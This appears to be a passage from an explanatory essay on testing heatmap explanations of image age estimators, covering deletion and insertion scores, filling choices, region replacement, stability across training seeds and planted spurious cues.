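Here Δ(j) is the number of years by which replacing the region in position j lowers the estimate. With four regions the multipliers are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the best order gives 24 + 3 − 1.5 + 7.5 = 33. A random order gives zero on average, so zero is a convenient standard for failure.

The second row shows the result when the program ranks the regions by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) saw something similar in networks that classify gender from a face (*Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*). They covered pixels in order of absolute relevance, and the accuracy of one group of networks rose slightly when 31.6% of the picture was covered. They attributed this to an uneven mixture of positive and negative scores among the covered pixels.

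When cues overlap, deletion and insertion can give different areas. In the earlier example with grey hair and wrinkles, removing the wrinkles first takes the estimate from 60 to 50 and then to 40, which follows the straight line, so the area is 0. Putting the wrinkles back first takes it from 40 to 55 and then to 60, so the area is 5. Hama and colleagues prove that the two areas together average zero when the order is random, even when cues overlap. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues add the two areas for this kind of comparison and divide by the distance between the first and last outputs, so that faces with a large age gap don't dominate.

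### The choice of filling

The result also depends on what goes into the gaps. Suppose that the program uses a blurred copy of the photograph instead of an average face. Blurring removes most wrinkles, so replacing the eyes lowers the estimate by 14 years. A blurred white hat is still white, so replacing it lowers the estimate by only 1. If the cheeks and mouth have the same effects as before, the estimate ends at 47 and two competing heatmaps change places:

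| Ranking in the heatmap | Area with the average face | Area with the blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hat, cheeks, mouth | 33 | 27.5 |
| Eyes, cheeks, hat, mouth | 30 | 29.5 |

Both results are valid. Using the average face shows how the age estimate changes when a typical head replaces the hat, and blurring shows how it changes when the hat loses its texture. Someone who suspects that the hat resembles white hair should avoid blurring, because it preserves the hat's colour.

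A uniform filling can also create misleading images. Hama and colleagues mention that the first pixels inserted into a grey picture may form an oval, which a classifier could take for a balloon. With a face, the first patches might show two eyes on a grey background, a kind of picture no age estimator has learned from. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to unreported choices such as the filling. When two heatmaps are compared, everything except the scores has to stay fixed. *MCIR* lists the model, the test examples, the replacement rule, the measure and the order of the steps, because a change in any of them could be mistaken for a difference between the maps.

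This may be why published comparisons disagree about methods. Binder and colleagues tested object classifiers by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred ones. Several versions of LRP did much better than integrated gradients, and so did guided backpropagation, despite its failure under randomisation. The *XpertAI* study filled the gaps with values from other examples. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did better than LRP, with an average area of 1.36 against 0.78 when both used nine range experts. Hama and colleagues tested models of house prices and particle collisions and found KernelSHAP best and integrated gradients nearly as good, but they did not test LRP. There is no comparable ranking for age estimation from faces.

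Letzgus and colleagues also used deletion to test whether the reference value had the intended effect. On the digits, they subtracted the scores for the lower ranges from the full heatmap and deleted pixels in order of the remaining scores. The output fell to roughly the reference value and levelled off there. Deleting pixels in the order given by an age heatmap for "why 85 and not 77?" should likewise lower the estimate to about 77 before it levels off.

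Deletion and insertion test only the order of the scores. In the example with the average face, a heatmap with 10 years for the eyes, 8 for the hat, 4 for the cheeks and −2 for the mouth has the best possible order, and its scores correctly add up to 20, so it would pass both the deletion test and the conservation check. Yet replacing the hat lowers the estimate by 6 years, not 8. To check the number of years a heatmap gives a region, one has to replace that region and compare the change in the estimate with that number.

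### Replacing the eyes and mouth of old faces

The *XpertAI* study replaced regions in its experiment on faces, mainly to check whether the effects went in the direction the heatmaps indicated. Letzgus and colleagues averaged the LRP heatmaps of people whose predicted age was above 77. They used three range experts to explain these predictions relative to a young age or to 77.

The ordinary heatmap and the one relative to a young age were mostly red. The average map relative to 77 was more detailed. The eyes were still red, but the area around the nose and mouth was blue, especially the lips and teeth. According to this map, people's mouths made them look younger than the rest of their faces did. This did not show in the ordinary map, because the same area also contains a lot of evidence that a person is not a child.

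To test the two maps' opposite predictions about the mouth, the researchers calculated the average face over the whole collection, which contains more young people than old, and pasted its eyes or its mouth into the photographs. The average eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but the average mouth raised it for many people, even though that mouth was relatively young. The map relative to 77 was therefore right about the direction of both effects, and the ordinary map was wrong about the mouth in many cases.

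This is much better evidence than the appearance of a heatmap, because the result could easily have contradicted the map. Pasting in part of an average face leaves a seam and a slightly blurred patch, which could change the estimate on their own. Both replacements have these flaws, though, and a flaw that always raised or always lowered the estimate could not explain both results. A seam could still affect the estimate more in one place than in the other.

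It also doesn't show what about the mouth lowers the estimate. Smiling is one possible cause, since it lowered the average estimate for people over 60 in the paired test by Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, and the blue in the heatmap was strongest on the lips and teeth. If many of the old people were smiling, replacing their mouths would have removed some of the smiles. Sorting the photographs by expression before replacing the mouths would test this.

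Suppose the estimate is 85 and falls to 70 when the eyes are replaced with average ones. The map relative to 77 explains only the 8 years above 77, so it can't attribute the full 15-year drop to the eyes. The map's value for the eyes should instead be compared with the drop in max(0, estimate − 77), from 8 to 0.

Letzgus and colleagues did not replace the hair, the hairline or a hat, so their experiment does not directly support the claim about the baby's hat. Because it used the same kind of network and the same LRP rules, it is some evidence that these maps can correctly show whether a broad area of the face raises or lowers the estimated age. But it covered only estimates above the reference age, and the baby's was below. The average face would also be a poor replacement for a hat, because the top of an average picture is a blur of hair, foreheads and background.

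### Does the map survive retraining?

Training starts from random weights, at least in the new layers, and uses the photographs in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Two networks trained with different seeds can have the same error but rely on different cues, so a claim about how age estimators work in general should hold for several networks trained with different seeds.

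The most thorough test comes from models that estimate age from brain scans. In *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, Cho and Wallraven used 1,452 scans and trained a ResNet-50 with 100 seeds in each of four set-ups. In two set-ups they first registered the scans, warping each brain to fit a standard one, much like aligning faces. In two they also applied augmentation, training the network on randomly altered copies of the scans. They averaged each network's heatmaps over 146 test scans and counted the locations that stood out in more than half of the networks.

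The networks agreed most when the researchers used both registration and augmentation, and registration made the larger difference. With registered scans, the maps emphasised the fluid-filled ventricles and other deep structures, which are known to change with age, whereas without registration they emphasised the back of the brain. Cho and Wallraven warn against drawing conclusions from a single model, and the hat study's nine maps all came from one design trained on one collection. But Cho and Wallraven made their heatmaps with guided backpropagation, and the networks might disagree more or less under another method.

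For faces, Crawford and colleagues made LRP maps for 20 VGG-16 networks that recognise identity or gender, five for each combination of task and pretraining. The maps were largely unchanged between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. But the researchers had frozen all the convolutional layers and retrained only the last layer. They also used a mixture of LRP rules, which produces maps that get most of their fine detail from the convolutional layers. The maps could therefore have stayed alike even if the retrained layers had relied on the features quite differently.

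Networks pretrained on faces placed more relevance on the eyes and nose, while those pretrained on ImageNet placed more on outer features such as the hair, particularly when classifying gender. The hat study's estimator also started from ImageNet weights, which may partly explain its emphasis on the hairline. Comparing it with a version pretrained on faces would help test this.

Stability across seeds is evidence of a reliable heatmap only if the method has already passed the randomisation test, because a method that ignored the model would be perfectly stable. If the heatmaps vary, paired edits can show why. Suppose the heatmaps for five retrained networks attribute −1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 years to the same hat. If recolouring the hat changes all five age estimates by 4 years, the networks agree and the heatmaps are unreliable. If the measured changes rise and fall with the heatmap scores, the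 heatmaps reflect real differences in how the networks respond to the hat. The hat's effect is then specific to each network, but it still matters to anyone refused entry because of that network's estimate.

Newer studies make training with several seeds part of the method. *XAI-Refine* (2026), also on brain age, trains its model with several seeds at each stage and analyses every version in the same way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for spurious cues by comparing how different models rank the regions of an image. Individual heatmaps can change from seed to seed, but most of the paper's correlations between regional rankings stayed highly stable in two types of network. This suggests that a retraining test for a hat should compare scores for whole regions rather than single pixels.

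### Can the method find a planted cue?

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real age estimator. One way around this is to plant a cue in the training pictures, as *FaceX* does. Testing the heatmap method on a second network, trained without the cue, then shows whether the method highlights the cue even when the network never learned it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using knee X-rays, dog photographs and X-rays of children's hands. The hand task, sorting the X-rays into age groups, is close to facial age estimation. For it, they pasted a hospital's tag onto all the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background.

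They confirmed that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to new pictures, which is a paired edit. A network counted as relying on it if the addition moved more than 85% of the pictures into the age group that had carried the cue in training. It counted as normal if this happened for fewer than 10% with every cue. The researchers then compared the heatmaps using SSIM, treating values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. For the tag on the hand X-rays, they measured how closely the maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag:

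| Heatmap method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods correctly marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it considerably when the network ignored it. A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, as does a pale hat against dark hair, so a map may highlight either for that reason alone. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. The study did not include LRP.

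The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the participants knew about possible spurious cues. Participants clearly rejected such a classifier, with a median answer of 2, only if they knew about the cues and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has chosen.

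Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these similarity measures. In their simulation, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the same test for finding a known cue, compared with 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. They proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it, then tested whether a separate classifier could tell which kind of network a heatmap came from. The test used networks the classifier had not seen. An accuracy of 50% means the maps contain no usable information.

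On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture. When the shape belonged to the class that had carried the stripe in training, it was right 90% of the time even with no stripe in the picture. So the maps do contain information about a spurious cue, but Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't see it. Using so many networks also deals with a weakness in the earlier study, where a difference between two networks' maps could have come from their random seeds.

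The same design would work for hats. A researcher could train one group of age estimators on photographs in which mostly older people wear white hats, and another group on photographs in which hats are equally common at all ages. Both groups' training photographs would include hats, but hats would be linked to age only in the first group's, so only that group should learn to add years for them. The researcher could confirm this with paired edits before looking at any heatmaps.

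Suppose a white hat adds 8 years to the estimates of the first set and nothing to those of the second, while LRP assigns the hat 9 years in the first set and 3 in the second. LRP can then find the cue, but it also assigns about 3 years to a hat that has no effect. In another estimator of the same design, a score of 3 or 4 years would be weak evidence that the estimator relies on hats, and a score of 9 would be much stronger evidence.
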